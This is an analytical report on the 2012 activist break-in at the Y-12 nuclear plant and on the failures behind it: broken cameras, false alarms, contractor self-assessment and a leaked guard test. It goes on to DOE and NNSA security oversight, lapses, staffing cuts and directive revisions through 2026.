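Officials said the uranium had never been in danger. Steven Wyatt, NNSA's spokesman at Y-12, said guards would have repulsed a serious attack "well in advance of any credible threat." The Associated Press' *Intrusion embarrasses ‘Fort Knox of uranium’* (2012) reported that the building was also designed to survive a magnitude 7.7 earthquake, winds of 200 miles an hour and the impact of a small aircraft. Senator Bob Corker of Tennessee toured the site and said the activists would have had to pass many more layers of protection. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard professor who had also toured it, agreed that getting inside the building would be difficult.

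Peter Stockton, a former DOE security adviser then working for POGO, replied that heavily armed attackers willing to die could blow open a door or a wall. His organization had criticized the building's construction in a 2006 report, according to UNIDIR's *Challenges of Protecting US Nuclear Weapon Materials* (2023).

Bunn had no obvious reason to flatter NNSA, and the building would almost certainly have stopped three people with hammers. Wyatt's claim about the guards is much harder to accept. A strong wall gives guards time to arrive, but on July 28 they ignored the alarms, and the officer they eventually sent did not understand what was happening. NNSA had also reduced the time available to guards when it dropped plans, during the store's construction, for an extra barrier of the kind that protected other parts of the site. One official told Friedman's investigators that the building was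 strong enough without it, while others said that NNSA had wanted to save money.

The officials' argument also applied only to the new storage facility. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), Representative Loretta Sanchez called the facility "extremely robust" but contrasted it with a 60-year-old building nearby.

Air Force Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who led NNSA's task force on its security organization after the break-in, thought that planners had concentrated too much on the worst case. They had assumed that a force able to defeat terrorists could handle any smaller problem, or "lesser included", so they had never looked at smaller problems separately. A protest, for example, called for different skills, because guards had to recognize that the intruders were harmless and control them without shooting them.

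### Broken cameras, false alarms and split contracts

A fixed camera covering the spot where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months. It would have let a guard check the alarms without leaving his post. Y-12 had not classed its cameras as critical equipment, although NNSA's Pantex plant in Texas had. DOE required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but NNSA's policy set no time limit. A senior contractor official at Y-12 first said that staff had to repair critical items within five to ten days, then conceded that this was only a goal.

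Another device had a feature that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but that feature was not working either, and nobody knew for how long. Friedman did not name the feature in his public report, but he explained that nobody had noticed the fault because staff tested only whether the equipment was sending a signal, not whether all its functions worked. Sanchez told the House Armed Services subcommittee that some cameras were switched off.

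The sensors also produced hundreds of false alarms a day, or more than 70,000 a year. Almost none of the guards would ever have seen a real intruder. Bunn told the Associated Press that it was difficult to keep people constantly ready for an attack that never came. This partly explains why an officer would silence an alarm without looking out of the window.

Y-12 dealt with broken equipment through compensatory measures. If a camera failed, for example, the site could send an officer to inspect the fence whenever a sensor went off. This is reasonable for a few days, but at Y-12 it allowed managers to leave equipment broken, and one federal official told investigators that cost could make such a measure permanent. The greatest burden fell on the guards, who had to check a fence that had raised thousands of false alarms. A senior security official at NNSA headquarters thought the combination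 of false alarms and compensatory measures might have made them complacent.

Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) operated the plant and maintained its security equipment, including the cameras, while WSI Oak Ridge, formerly Wackenhut, supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. Officers starting a shift were not told which equipment was out of order, and often found out only when they tried to use it. The companies also disagreed about an $85 million program to install new security technology, with WSI raising many concerns and recommending that parts of the work be delayed. A joint group judged some of these concerns significant, but the B&W project manager put off many of them as "enhancements."

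That program made the backlog worse, because the same maintenance workers had to install the new equipment and repair the old. NNSA headquarters nevertheless recommended cutting the number of alarm technicians, although Y-12 had asked for more, according to an inspection by DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security after the break-in (ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014)).

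In December 2011 NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. WSI ended nightly patrols of the interior and reduced the number of roving patrols. It also planned to cut 70 jobs but canceled the plan after the break-in. NNSA officials said the savings were possible mainly because the site was changing its layout and had better technology. However, some of Y-12's cameras were not working while it was cutting patrols.

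Friedman called this "multiple system failures on several levels." Their combination probably did the damage, because each safeguard relied on another that was also failing. A guard could have compensated for a dead camera, and a working camera would have made it much easier to dismiss false alarms.

### How a site with these faults earned an "excellent" rating

Y-12 expected to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. NNSA had rated B&W's security work "excellent" the year before, which contributed to the company's $51 million incentive fee. Senior NNSA officials considered the plant one of the best performers in the complex. That summer it hosted experts from 20 countries at a conference on "best security practices", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *How an 82-year-old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities*.

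DOE's independent inspectors had already found broken cameras, careless maintenance and badly trained guards at Y-12 in 2010, the Washington Post reported after the break-in. Representative Marsha Blackburn complained to Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman that DOE had fixed the cameras "two years too late", according to Oak Ridge Today. NNSA pointed out that a more recent assessment, in May 2012, had found a high probability that the system would detect intruders. Friedman replied that this assessment had covered only the alarms. The alarms did detect the activists, as predicted, but the assessment had not tested whether anyone would respond.

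The contractors, B&W and WSI, assessed themselves, and NNSA's office at Y-12 used their assessments to write a quarterly report for headquarters. Headquarters then used the quarterly reports to rate the contractors, so a contractor could get a good rating without anyone testing the cameras. B&W also drafted its own annual evaluation, which NNSA officials reviewed, Sanchez said.

Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out what the faults together meant for the protection of a particular building.

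### The contractor assurance system

NNSA based this arrangement on its contractor assurance system, which made the contractor responsible for finding and correcting its own problems and for showing NNSA through its assessments that it had done so. Federal officials were supposed to watch the results without managing the work, an approach people in the agency called "eyes on, hands off." NNSA's security policies also let a contractor official decide how urgent a repair was, choose a compensatory measure and accept the remaining risk. A federal official had to approve such measures at Pantex, but not at Y-12.

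DOE had moved further in this direction in 2009 and 2010 by reducing its safety and security requirements. Secretary Steven Chu wanted contractors to see the department as a partner. In a plan later quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Poneman promised them flexibility to design their own protection "without excessive Federal oversight or overly-prescriptive Departmental requirements". He told the House that he had wanted to replace paperwork with real tests of performance.

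The aim was sensible, since a contractor's staff see the equipment every day and can find a fault long before an inspector arrives. Contractors had also complained for years that federal officials imposed too many rules, and Baker and Hamilton had agreed with them about Los Alamos in 2000. But the new arrangement also produced plenty of paperwork. Finan found that federal officials had lost sight of how well security worked, and the contractors' assessments mostly described their procedures. Independent inspectors concluded that these reports had "essentially blinded" NNSA's leaders to the plant's condition.

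When Friedman's investigators asked federal officials at Y-12 why they had not acted on the growing backlog, the officials said under the new system "they could no longer intervene." They believed they could not make the contractor repair a fault if it had identified the fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One official had also received instructions to evaluate only whether the contractor accomplished its mission, not "how" it did its work.

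NNSA's leaders disputed this interpretation. In February 2013 a senior official said that "eyes on, hands off" had never applied to security, and that some federal staff had misunderstood the policy. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), Poneman compared the problem to the children's game of Telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on.

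The officials at Y-12 had good reason for their interpretation. About a week before the break-in, NNSA's head of defense programs, Donald Cook, had said that he had wanted "eyes on, hands off" oversight of the laboratories and plants for years. Finan told another House panel that under the policy, NNSA's staff were "not really to interact with the contractor in executing security duties", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Poneman's written answers to Sanchez also suggest that the problem was more than a simple misunderstanding. He attributed the break-in partly to an overly broad delegation of authority to the contractor, and said that inappropriate or ambiguous provisions in NNSA's policies had made it possible.

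Neile Miller, NNSA's deputy administrator, agreed in written answers that her agency's local officials had no part in setting the priority of camera repairs or approving compensatory measures, because NNSA's directives, as Y-12 applied them, left both to the contractor. She wrote that the officials did not understand how much the accumulated faults weakened the whole system, and that a compensatory measure was often cheaper for the contractor than a repair. She did not suggest that the officials had been unable to warn headquarters. Finan's task force found that some staff elsewhere in NNSA had tried to raise problems and that middle managers had suppressed them.

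The break-in gave Congress an argument against further deregulation. The House had recently passed a defense bill that would have limited DOE's power to oversee NNSA and its contractors, and laboratory directors were complaining of too much supervision. GAO's Mark Gaffigan testified that the problems in the weapons complex came from ineffective rather than excessive oversight (POGO's *Extensive Oversight of Nuclear Weapons Facilities Not Such Bad Idea After All*). Poneman agreed that burdensome security rules had not caused the break-in, and NNSA's administrator promised to withdraw the security policies that the agency had used in place of DOE's.

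### What a plant can show about a laboratory

As at Y-12, NNSA relied on contractors at the weapons laboratories to assess themselves. In 2008 Livermore gave its own physical security passing marks, and NNSA's officials at the site agreed. DOE's independent inspectors then tested it and gave the lowest possible rating to the guards' performance and the physical protection of classified material, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). After the Y-12 break-in, inspectors found immature contractor assurance systems and weak federal supervision at other NNSA sites as well.

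We can learn much less from the physical failures about how laboratories lose information. Rice and her companions were outsiders who cut through fences and set off alarms. Wen Ho Lee and Jessica Quintana had permission to be where they were, and no alarm sounded when they copied files. Perfect cameras and alert guards at the perimeter would not have stopped either of them. The activists also wanted to be found, whereas someone who takes a secret usually hopes to go unnoticed.

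### The leaked guard test

B&W halted nuclear operations at Y-12 on August 1 for retraining, and the plant stayed shut for about two weeks. On August 27 inspectors from DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security, which Glenn Podonsky headed, began a full examination of the plant's security, which included a written test for the guards. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, an inspector riding in a WSI patrol vehicle found a copy of the next day's test, and Friedman's staff later confirmed that WSI had circulated the answers too.

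The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the test spread. The inspectors had sent it to B&W and NNSA's local office so that selected officials, called trusted agents, could check it for accuracy. B&W forwarded it to a manager at WSI who was not a trusted agent, and he passed it to two officers. One of them commented on the questions, mentioned them at the guard force's daily planning meeting, and emailed them to the shift captains as a study aid. The captains and lieutenants then sent the questions further down the ranks.

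WSI's staff all denied intending to cheat. Several supervisors said they had not noticed the heading that labeled the document a test key. Friedman had no direct evidence that they were lying but called their testimony "questionable." The officer who sent the questions to the captains had warned in the same email that it would "not be a good idea" for a guard to have them in hand during an audit. WSI later gave B&W two copies of this email, one of which lacked that phrase. WSI fired the officer, who said he had considered altering the message because people might misunderstand it, decided against it, and then printed the altered version by mistake.

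It is hard to believe nobody realized what the document was. The warning about an audit is especially hard to explain if the questions were ordinary training material. The Inspector General had already reported in January 2004 that two Y-12 guards saw computer simulations of a mock attack before taking part in it. The Inspector General had also heard of improper conduct in tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

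The inspectors wrote a new test. Friedman was also concerned that they had needed the contractor's help with the old one. The federal security official at Y-12 had also received the old test, but said it was not his role to comment. Podonsky's staff explained that federal officials at many sites knew too little about guard operations to review such questions, and that inspectors had to ask contractors because of the "eyes on, hands off" approach. NNSA denied that its system had contributed to the leak and blamed a contractor official for abusing the position of trusted agent. The official's conduct does explain the leak, but Friedman was right that a company should not normally review a test of its own employees.

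### Who lost their jobs

WSI fired Kirk Garland, the first guard to reach the activists, in a letter dated August 10. He had worked at nuclear weapons sites for 30 years. According to POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, the company accused him of turning his back on the intruders. He did not recall doing so, and Rice said he had never taken his eyes off them. Friedman's investigators, however, reported that the first officer had looked away. Rice also believed Garland had saved her life by not escalating the situation, according to Longreads' *The Prophets of Oak Ridge* (2013).

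POGO argued that Garland was a scapegoat and the only person to lose his job over the break-in. Poneman told the House in September that five guards had been "fired, demoted, or suspended without pay", which does not contradict POGO's claim that only Garland lost his job. Six senior managers at the two contractors had also left their posts at Y-12, some by retiring, and NNSA had reassigned two senior federal security officials. Garland made serious mistakes by the standards of his job. But the activists were already at the wall when he arrived, and he had no part in deciding how quickly to repair the cameras or whether to cut patrols. His restraint also deserves some credit, because a guard who followed the usual procedure more aggressively might have shot three unarmed people.

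NNSA quickly put the guards under B&W's control by making WSI a B&W subcontractor, and told B&W to explain why it should not lose its own contract. After the leaked test, WSI lost the work. B&W took over a force of more than 500 guards, Oak Ridge Today reported. By March 2013 NNSA had chosen a new company to run the plant. The new contract, which also covered Pantex, barred the operator from hiring another firm to guard the sites. Miller acknowledged that this would probably cost more, but thought keeping the contracts separate was too risky.

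The merger addressed a real problem by making one company responsible for both the cameras and the guards who relied on them, but it did not by itself improve federal oversight of that company. DOE also promised tests with little or no notice, repaired the cameras, greatly reduced false alarms and began to add barriers around the uranium store. Auditors later criticized some of the plant's upgrades.

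### Sabotage or protest?

Prosecutors first charged the activists with trespassing, a misdemeanor, and with damaging government property. When the three refused to plead guilty, prosecutors replaced the trespassing charge with one under the Sabotage Act, a wartime law with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The act applies to people who damage national-defense premises with intent to "injure, interfere with, or obstruct the national defense."

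A jury convicted all three on both counts in May 2013. On February 18, 2014, Judge Amul Thapar sentenced Rice to 35 months in prison and the two men to 62 months each. They also had to pay $52,953 in restitution, according to *Three Individuals Convicted Of Sabotage At The Y-12 National Security Complex Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, 2014). The appeals court later put the damage at about $8,000.

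On May 8, 2015, the Sixth Circuit overturned the sabotage convictions by two votes to one. The activists admitted that they had damaged the premises, so the case depended on their intent. Judge Raymond Kethledge wrote that the government had to prove that they had either consciously wanted to interfere with the national defense or known that their actions were practically certain to do so. He defined the national defense as the country's capacity to wage war and defend against attack. Cutting a fence or delaying a shipment was not enough unless it affected that capacity.

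Judge Kethledge found no evidence that the break-in had interfered with the national defense. Y-12 made parts and stored uranium but held no nuclear weapons, and the government did not claim that the 15-day shutdown had affected the arsenal. Nor had the activists diverted the guards from defending the country, since responding to intruders was the guards' job. Kethledge wrote that slashing the tires of an F-15 fighter at a frontline base in Alaska would be sabotage, but doing the same to one in a museum would not.

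Prosecutors also cited Rice's statement that she went to Y-12 to "begin the work of disarmament", which would certainly affect the nation's ability to fight. Kethledge answered that disarmament was her motive, which the law distinguishes from intent. Her immediate purpose in hanging a banner was to protest, even if she hoped protests would eventually bring about disarmament. He contrasted the case with one from the 1980s, in which protesters had used a jackhammer on the lid of a missile silo and said they were trying to disable the missile.

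Judge Danny Boggs dissented, arguing that the law does not require any particular amount of interference and that a person who tries to obstruct weapons production can intend to succeed even if the attempt is hopeless. When asked whether he hoped to interfere with the plant's operations, Walli had testified that he wanted "all the criminal activities to stop." Boggs thought a reasonable jury could believe him.

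The majority drew a more useful distinction than Boggs did. If a distant hope of disarmament were enough to prove sabotage, prosecutors could treat almost any antinuclear protester who damaged a fence at a weapons site as a saboteur. Boggs was right, though, that a saboteur doesn't have to be effective, and Walli's answer is the best evidence for his position.

The court upheld the convictions for damaging property but threw out the sentences, because Thapar had set them together with the sentences for sabotage. It sent the case back for resentencing and expected the recommended terms to be substantially shorter than the time the three had already spent in custody.

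## Security and oversight from 2013 to 2026

In January 2013, less than six months after the break-in at Y-12, Congress set up a panel to advise on how the government should run the nuclear weapons complex. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's strategic nuclear forces. The panel covered security, but its main task was to judge whether the semi-autonomous agency that Congress had created in 1999 worked.

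### Two reviews of NNSA's independence

The Augustine-Mies panel concluded in *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise* (2014) that the 1999 law making NNSA a separate organization inside DOE had not worked. The law did not settle how NNSA should deal with the rest of the department's headquarters. NNSA built up its own staff for many functions that DOE staff also performed, which blurred responsibility for decisions. The panel also thought the partnership between the government and the laboratories had decayed. Too many federal officials were checking individual transactions, and too few were judging how well a laboratory did its job.

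The Rudman panel had complained of much the same confusion in 1999 and recommended more independence for the weapons program. Augustine and Mies wanted less independence and proposed folding NNSA back into the department, which would be renamed the Department of Energy and Nuclear Security. The Secretary would be plainly responsible for nuclear weapons, with a director who would serve for at least six years. They rejected a fully independent agency because it would have no Cabinet member to advocate for it. They also wanted to replace the contractors' large annual awards with fixed fees. By contrast, the 2006 contract at Los Alamos had put 70 percent of a much larger fee at risk.

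It is debatable how much NNSA's record shows about semi-autonomy, because the agency never had all the independence that Congress intended. President Clinton took much of it back when he signed the law. Augustine and Mies allowed for this by saying that the reform, as the government had carried it out, had failed.

GAO looked at security alone in *Nuclear Security* (May 2014). It found that NNSA had acted quickly after the break-in, the worst security failure in NNSA's history. Two years later, however, NNSA still had no clear vision for its security program and no strategy that set deadlines and assigned responsibilities.

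Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine and the National Academy of Public Administration to follow NNSA's reforms, rather than putting the agency back into the department. In its final review in 2020, their joint panel reported that relations between NNSA, the rest of DOE and the laboratories had improved considerably, and that NNSA had at last written down its strategy and the division of responsibilities. The panel was less impressed by efforts to remove burdensome rules, and it thought NNSA still lacked good ways to measure whether its reforms were working. The review is encouraging evidence that people can make an awkward structure work if they get on, but it provides little evidence about whether secrets were any safer, because the panel was not examining that.

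### What $50 million bought at Y-12

Y-12 finished installing a new security system in 2013, on schedule and within budget, and the system met every requirement in the project's plan. But it did not meet the plant's security needs, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015).

The project began in 2004, after the Inspector General had told DOE to combine its separate systems for personnel security and access control. NNSA chose Argus, a system Livermore had developed, as the standard for its sites. Argus was supposed to let one set of operators watch the alarms and control who entered each area. NNSA made $80 million available for Y-12, which was not enough to replace everything, so managers dropped the replacement of old sensors and alarm wiring from the plan. Y-12 spent a little more than $50 million.

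Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, and managers had connected it to the old sensors. False and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent when it came into use. Y-12 took steps to reduce them after the break-in, but between May 2012 and July 2014 they still made up more than 35 percent of the alarms that operators handled in an average month. Operators told the auditors that the constant interruptions kept them from doing their jobs efficiently.

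Y-12 began switching to Argus around the end of 2011, about half a year before the three activists cut the fences. The new system had therefore probably added to the many false alarms that led guards to ignore alarms.

Access control was further behind. Y-12 used Argus to check the new federal identity badges at only about 1 percent of its buildings. In areas that protected nuclear material but did not use Argus, it spent more than $1 million upgrading an older system that could not be connected to the new one, and the operators' workload increased.

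They also had trouble with the maps on their screens, which showed parking lots and other clutter and used different labels from the old system. Staff had raised concerns by June 2011. That September, the system's owner received a list of almost 150 discrepancies. A month later the list had grown to nearly 200, including 36 that were critical to how the system worked. The project manager postponed fixing them until after the changeover, and security officials were asked not to raise them at the daily project meeting. Nearly half of the significant problems remained at the time of the audit. B&W's project manager had similarly dismissed the guard company's concerns about new security technology, apparently on the same project.

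In late 2012 Y-12 paid consultants nearly $1.3 million to review the installation. The consultants and the project's managers at the time both concluded that it needed extensive reengineering. The site estimated in a review that meeting all its security needs would cost about $300 million, although NNSA told the auditors that the true cost was unknown. Until it received the money, Y-12 planned to cover the gaps with extra staff, another open-ended compensatory measure.

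POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* blamed a lack of fiscal discipline, noting that NNSA had spent less than 65 percent of the money set aside. (POGO also described the project as a result of the break-in, but the project began eight years earlier.) The criticism is partly fair, since roughly $30 million went unspent while operators worked with obsolete sensors. But even the full $80 million would have covered barely a quarter of the site's estimated needs. The greater failure was that managers removed some of the most important parts from the plan and then judged the project's success against what remained.

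### Lapses since 2013

In the best-known case at a weapons laboratory in these years, Los Alamos physicist Turab Lookman falsely told a counterintelligence officer in November 2017 that he had never been recruited by, or applied to, the Thousand Talents Program, through which the Chinese government recruits scientists working abroad. He pleaded guilty in January 2020 to making a false statement, and a judge later sentenced him to five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge him with mishandling classified information or accuse him of giving any to China. The lie mattered because DOE relies on honest answers about foreign ties when it decides whom to trust with secrets.

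In December 2012, employees of the Los Alamos contractor failed to control information associated with a classified shipment, and NNSA fined the company $192,500 in the summer of 2015 (Bradley, 2015, *NNSA Fines LANL for Violations of Classification Policies*). In the final notice, NNSA reminded the contractor that it had to protect even "unaccountable classified matter" (quoted in ExchangeMonitor, 2015, *LANS Issued Final Notice for Lack of Control of Classified Matter*). A site must keep such material safe but need not track it item by item. The two hard drives in 2000 had been in the same category.

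That September, DOE also told Los Alamos managers to pay more attention to carrying out corrective actions after staff had misclassified information, Bradley and Tabirian (2015) reported in *DOE*. Misclassifying a document is dangerous because people who handle it afterward can expose a secret even when they follow the rules. In February 2016 the department cited B&W, by then the former operator of Y-12, for unauthorized handling and disposal of classified matter at the plant (Department of Energy, *Notices of Violation*).

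The Department of Energy keeps an undated list of its security enforcement cases, which shows how widespread such problems are. These cases involved classified material or the means of reaching it:

- Staff at Sandia put classified information on unapproved computer systems and may have disclosed it to people without authority to see it.
- Sandia also lost control of items that were classified because of how they looked, so that anyone who saw one might learn something secret.
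- At Y-12, someone compromised classified combinations.
- Idaho National Laboratory, which is not a weapons laboratory, stored and protected classified matter improperly.
- At the Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear weapon parts, classified information reached people who lacked the proper clearance or any need to know it.

Kansas City is the clearest case of compromise on the list. A separate page of Department of Energy notices includes a loss of classified matter at Los Alamos.

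### Phones and other devices in secure areas

Some of the most frequent recent lapses involved employees bringing phones and similar devices into security areas. DOE calls these devices "controlled articles" and restricts them there because they can record or transmit what goes on around them.

In October 2024 the Department of Energy (2024) wrote to Thomas Mason, the director of Los Alamos, about repeated incidents of this kind between October 2023 and February 2024. Triad National Security, in which the University of California was again a partner, had taken over the laboratory in 2018. Ten months after the Los Alamos letter, the department sent Livermore a similar one, *Enforcement Letter, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2025). Sandia also had cases, one of which involved a Bluetooth device.

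Livermore responded partly by reminding people of the rules, especially in buildings where incidents had increased. The laboratory was also reviewing electronic detectors it might install, and the Department of Energy (2025) decided to take no further action for the time being. That decision seems proportionate, since most of the incidents were probably honest mistakes. But a detector can more easily stop someone who has forgotten they are carrying a phone than another briefing can, and DOE's inspectors had made a similar point about Los Alamos in 2006.

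Even if all the incidents were innocent, they help show how well a barrier works. An employee who can absentmindedly carry a phone past the door could also carry in a phone on purpose, or something smaller, like Quintana's thumb drive.

### Secrets on unapproved computers in Santa Barbara

A more serious case occurred at the Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, California. The laboratory is part of the Nevada National Security Sites, a group of facilities that includes the former nuclear test site. In March 2024, Mission Support and Test Services, the company that runs the laboratory for NNSA, discovered that classified information had passed through computer systems not approved to handle it, according to a letter from the Department of Energy (2025).

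The company closed the incident in DOE's security database in August 2024 and reported the closure to the department's counterintelligence office in February 2025. DOE's enforcement staff visited in June and opened a formal investigation on September 10, about a year and a half after the discovery. *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the laboratory's operator faced a penalty of $196,350 in November 2026 for mishandling classified information. The penalty almost certainly concerns the same incident.

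After Quintana took documents home in 2006, NNSA proposed fines within nine months of the police finding them. In the Santa Barbara case it took more than two and a half years, possibly because the investigation was more complicated. A penalty that arrives so late can do little to change the habits of the people responsible, some of whom will have moved on.

The amount is also small. It is less than $4,000 above the 2015 fine at Los Alamos, so it is considerably lower after inflation, and the University of California paid $2.8 million in 2007. However, DOE has made it harder for contractors to pass on some of the costs. Its letter told the company to account separately for its spending on the investigation, because federal law restricts repayment of such costs.

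In November 2025 PanTeXas Deterrence, which operates the Pantex plant, found that someone had left a classified desktop computer unattended and without proper protection. The Department of Energy (2026) announced an investigation of the incident on July 29, 2026.

In both cases the contractor found and reported the problem, as contractors are supposed to do when they assess themselves. But as with the earlier incident counts at Los Alamos, the number of cases is a poor guide to how secure the sites are.

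### Cybersecurity findings that come back

The Inspector General's public reports on computers mostly concern unclassified systems. They are still relevant to protecting secrets, because Wen Ho Lee moved weapon codes to an unclassified network and the staff in Santa Barbara used computers not approved for classified work.

In fiscal year 2025, the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General issued 33 cybersecurity findings to the department's sites and programs, 13 of which repeated findings from earlier years, according to its report *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026). Managers accepted most of the report's 73 recommendations, but those at two locations disagreed with nine. The weaknesses arose partly because managers had not responded to the risk of people having access to systems they did not need. The public version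 does not name the sites, so readers cannot tell whether the weapons laboratories did better or worse than the rest of the department.

The accounting firm KPMG audited how DOE governs its computers as a whole. The public summary, in the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), describes out-of-date contracts and policies and an incomplete inventory of information systems. The contracts may be the more important problem, because a new security requirement may not bind a contractor until the department adds it to the contract. Something similar had happened with the 1999 order on computer ports.

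The Department of Energy (DOE) accepted all 11 of KPMG's recommendations. In December 2025, its Office of Inspector General had also included cybersecurity in its annual list of the department's main problems, *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). MeriTalk reported that DOE had no department-wide framework for governing cybersecurity or artificial intelligence.

### Fewer federal overseers

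NNSA tried to hire more federal employees in 2024, after Congress repealed a limit on their number. Its federal workforce peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024. By the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, the agency had lost 236 of those employees, or 11.9 percent, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026. The remaining 1,755 oversee about 70,000 contractor employees, or roughly 40 each, while the agency has more work than at any point since the Cold War.

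The staff losses began with a presidential hiring freeze on January 20, 2025. Soon afterward, the Trump administration fired hundreds of NNSA employees to cut costs across the Energy Department. The agency's acting head then rescinded all but 28 of the firings, according to AP.

NNSA hired 35 federal employees in 2025 and lost 256, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), which cites GAO's full report. Most of those who left did so by choice, including 112 who had accepted a government-wide offer of paid leave followed by resignation or retirement. The hiring freeze exempted national security jobs, but the exemption evidently did not help much. NNSA hired two people in the spring quarter of 2025, compared with 95 in its best quarter of 2024.

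A shortage of money does not explain this, because NNSA's budget for federal salaries and expenses rose from $475 million to $525 million over the period that GAO studied. The administration has asked for $577.1 million for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, which also gives the earlier figures. The agency was already short of staff before the freeze. One of its studies had put the best size for its federal workforce at the equivalent of 2,369 full-time employees by fiscal year 2026.

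The effect on security is harder to measure. NNSA officials told GAO that they had scaled back some federal oversight, including oversight of how contractors protect nuclear materials. Newhouse (2026) reported this under the headline *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*. At one field office, which GAO did not name, the number of staff overseeing the protection of nuclear materials fell by about 40 percent. That office may or may not be one of the Nevada, Los Alamos and Y-12 field offices, which lost about 21, 18 and 15 percent of their total staff, respectively.

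A 40 percent loss of security staff at a field office might mean only a handful of people, because these staffs can be very small, as the team reviewing classified computers at Los Alamos was in 2006. But in an office that size, each person lost may be the only one who knew a particular system, and those who remain may have little time to leave their desks.

An NNSA spokesperson told USA TODAY in 2025 that the reductions "remain manageable." Marvin Adams, who had led the agency's defense programs until that January, worried that the cuts would delay warhead deliveries. Officials told GAO they hoped to make up for lost staff with technology, including AI, but acknowledged that restrictions on its use in classified settings limited how much it could help.

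There is no evidence so far that the cuts caused a lapse. The Santa Barbara incident came to light before they began. The Pantex incident happened during them, but it involved an unattended computer, and employees also made that sort of mistake when NNSA was growing. A shortage of federal staff was not the main problem at Y-12 in 2012 either. The agency has, however, lost some of its ability to notice if faults start to accumulate again, and the effects of that loss would probably not show up for years.

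### Project Velocity

On August 13, 2026, while NNSA was short of staff, DOE announced that it had revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and plants and canceled four others, in an initiative it called Project Velocity. Contractors must follow the directives included in their contracts.

DOE argued that the changes would modernize its sites by moving from "procedural compliance to performance-based accountability." Baker and Hamilton, and later Augustine and Mies, had wanted a similar shift. NNSA had already been experimenting on its own. One reform in its Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative, which GAO reviewed in 2025, waived a DOE project order for low-risk, commercial-type construction. NNSA built an emergency operations center under a related pilot.

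Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that fund the department, raised the main objections in a letter to the acting Inspector General on November 20, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They wrote that Project Velocity had weakened safety protections, ended standardized reporting of accidents and injuries, and abolished formal ways of settling disputes. They also complained that DOE had not explained how it chose the directives, and asked whether contractors had proposed or drafted any of the new wording.

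Murray and Kaptur did not name a security directive among the 50, and their letter does not show that DOE relaxed any rule on guards, clearances or classified information. They complained about the reporting of accidents and injuries. Contractors record security incidents in a separate database, which DOE's investigators were still using in July 2026.

The changes could still affect security, for example by influencing whether a federal official challenges a contractor over a broken camera. Murray and Kaptur asked whether leaving key decisions to contractors and shortening federal reviews would make it harder for DOE to monitor the contractors. DOE had made a very similar argument for such changes in the years before the break-in at Y-12, where federal officials came to believe that they could not intervene.

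The comparison is inconclusive because DOE may have written the new directives more carefully. But judging contractors by performance requires staff who can test it, and NNSA had fewer of them in 2026 than when it began rebuilding its workforce in 2024. Murray and Kaptur asked the Inspector General to examine whether DOE still had the authority and technical ability to judge contractors this way, and requested a briefing within 30 days on how the office would proceed.

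## Why repeated reforms did not prevent further lapses

After each serious lapse between 1999 and 2012, the government or its contractors changed something, and most of the changes addressed a real fault.

| Reform | Cause it addressed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: controls on classified computers and their ports | Wen Ho Lee had moved secret files to an open network and to tapes | In 2006 Jessica Quintana copied files through open ports |
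| 1999–2000: a security czar, then NNSA | Too many DOE offices shared responsibility for security | In 2000 officials disagreed about who was responsible for the team that lost two hard drives |
| 2000: bar codes, vault logs and a partial return to item-by-item tracking | Nobody recorded who took the drives | In 2004 staff searched for two disks that existed only in the inventory database |
| 2004–2005: a shutdown, central libraries and far fewer disks | Part-time custodians lost count of disks | In 2006 Quintana used a thumb drive that was on nobody's list |
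| 2006: a new contractor with a larger fee at risk | Poor management by the University of California | Quintana took the documents eight weeks after the handover, and officials emailed weapon secrets in early 2007 |
| 2007: sealed ports and searches at vault doors | Nothing stopped an insider from carrying files out | In 2012 Los Alamos staff failed to control information about a classified shipment |
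| 2009–2010: fewer DOE rules and more reliance on contractors' self-assessments | Burdensome paperwork and supervision | In 2012 federal officials at Y-12 believed they could not make the contractor repair broken cameras |
| 2012–2013: repaired cameras, and one company in charge of both guards and equipment at Y-12 | A repair backlog and split contracts | No similar break-in has become public, but false alarms were still common in 2014 |

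The Lee and Quintana cases are the closest to a repeat, since both insiders copied classified files onto portable media. In most of the other cases, security failed in a different way despite the previous reform, so one explanation is unlikely to cover them all.

### Rules and authority

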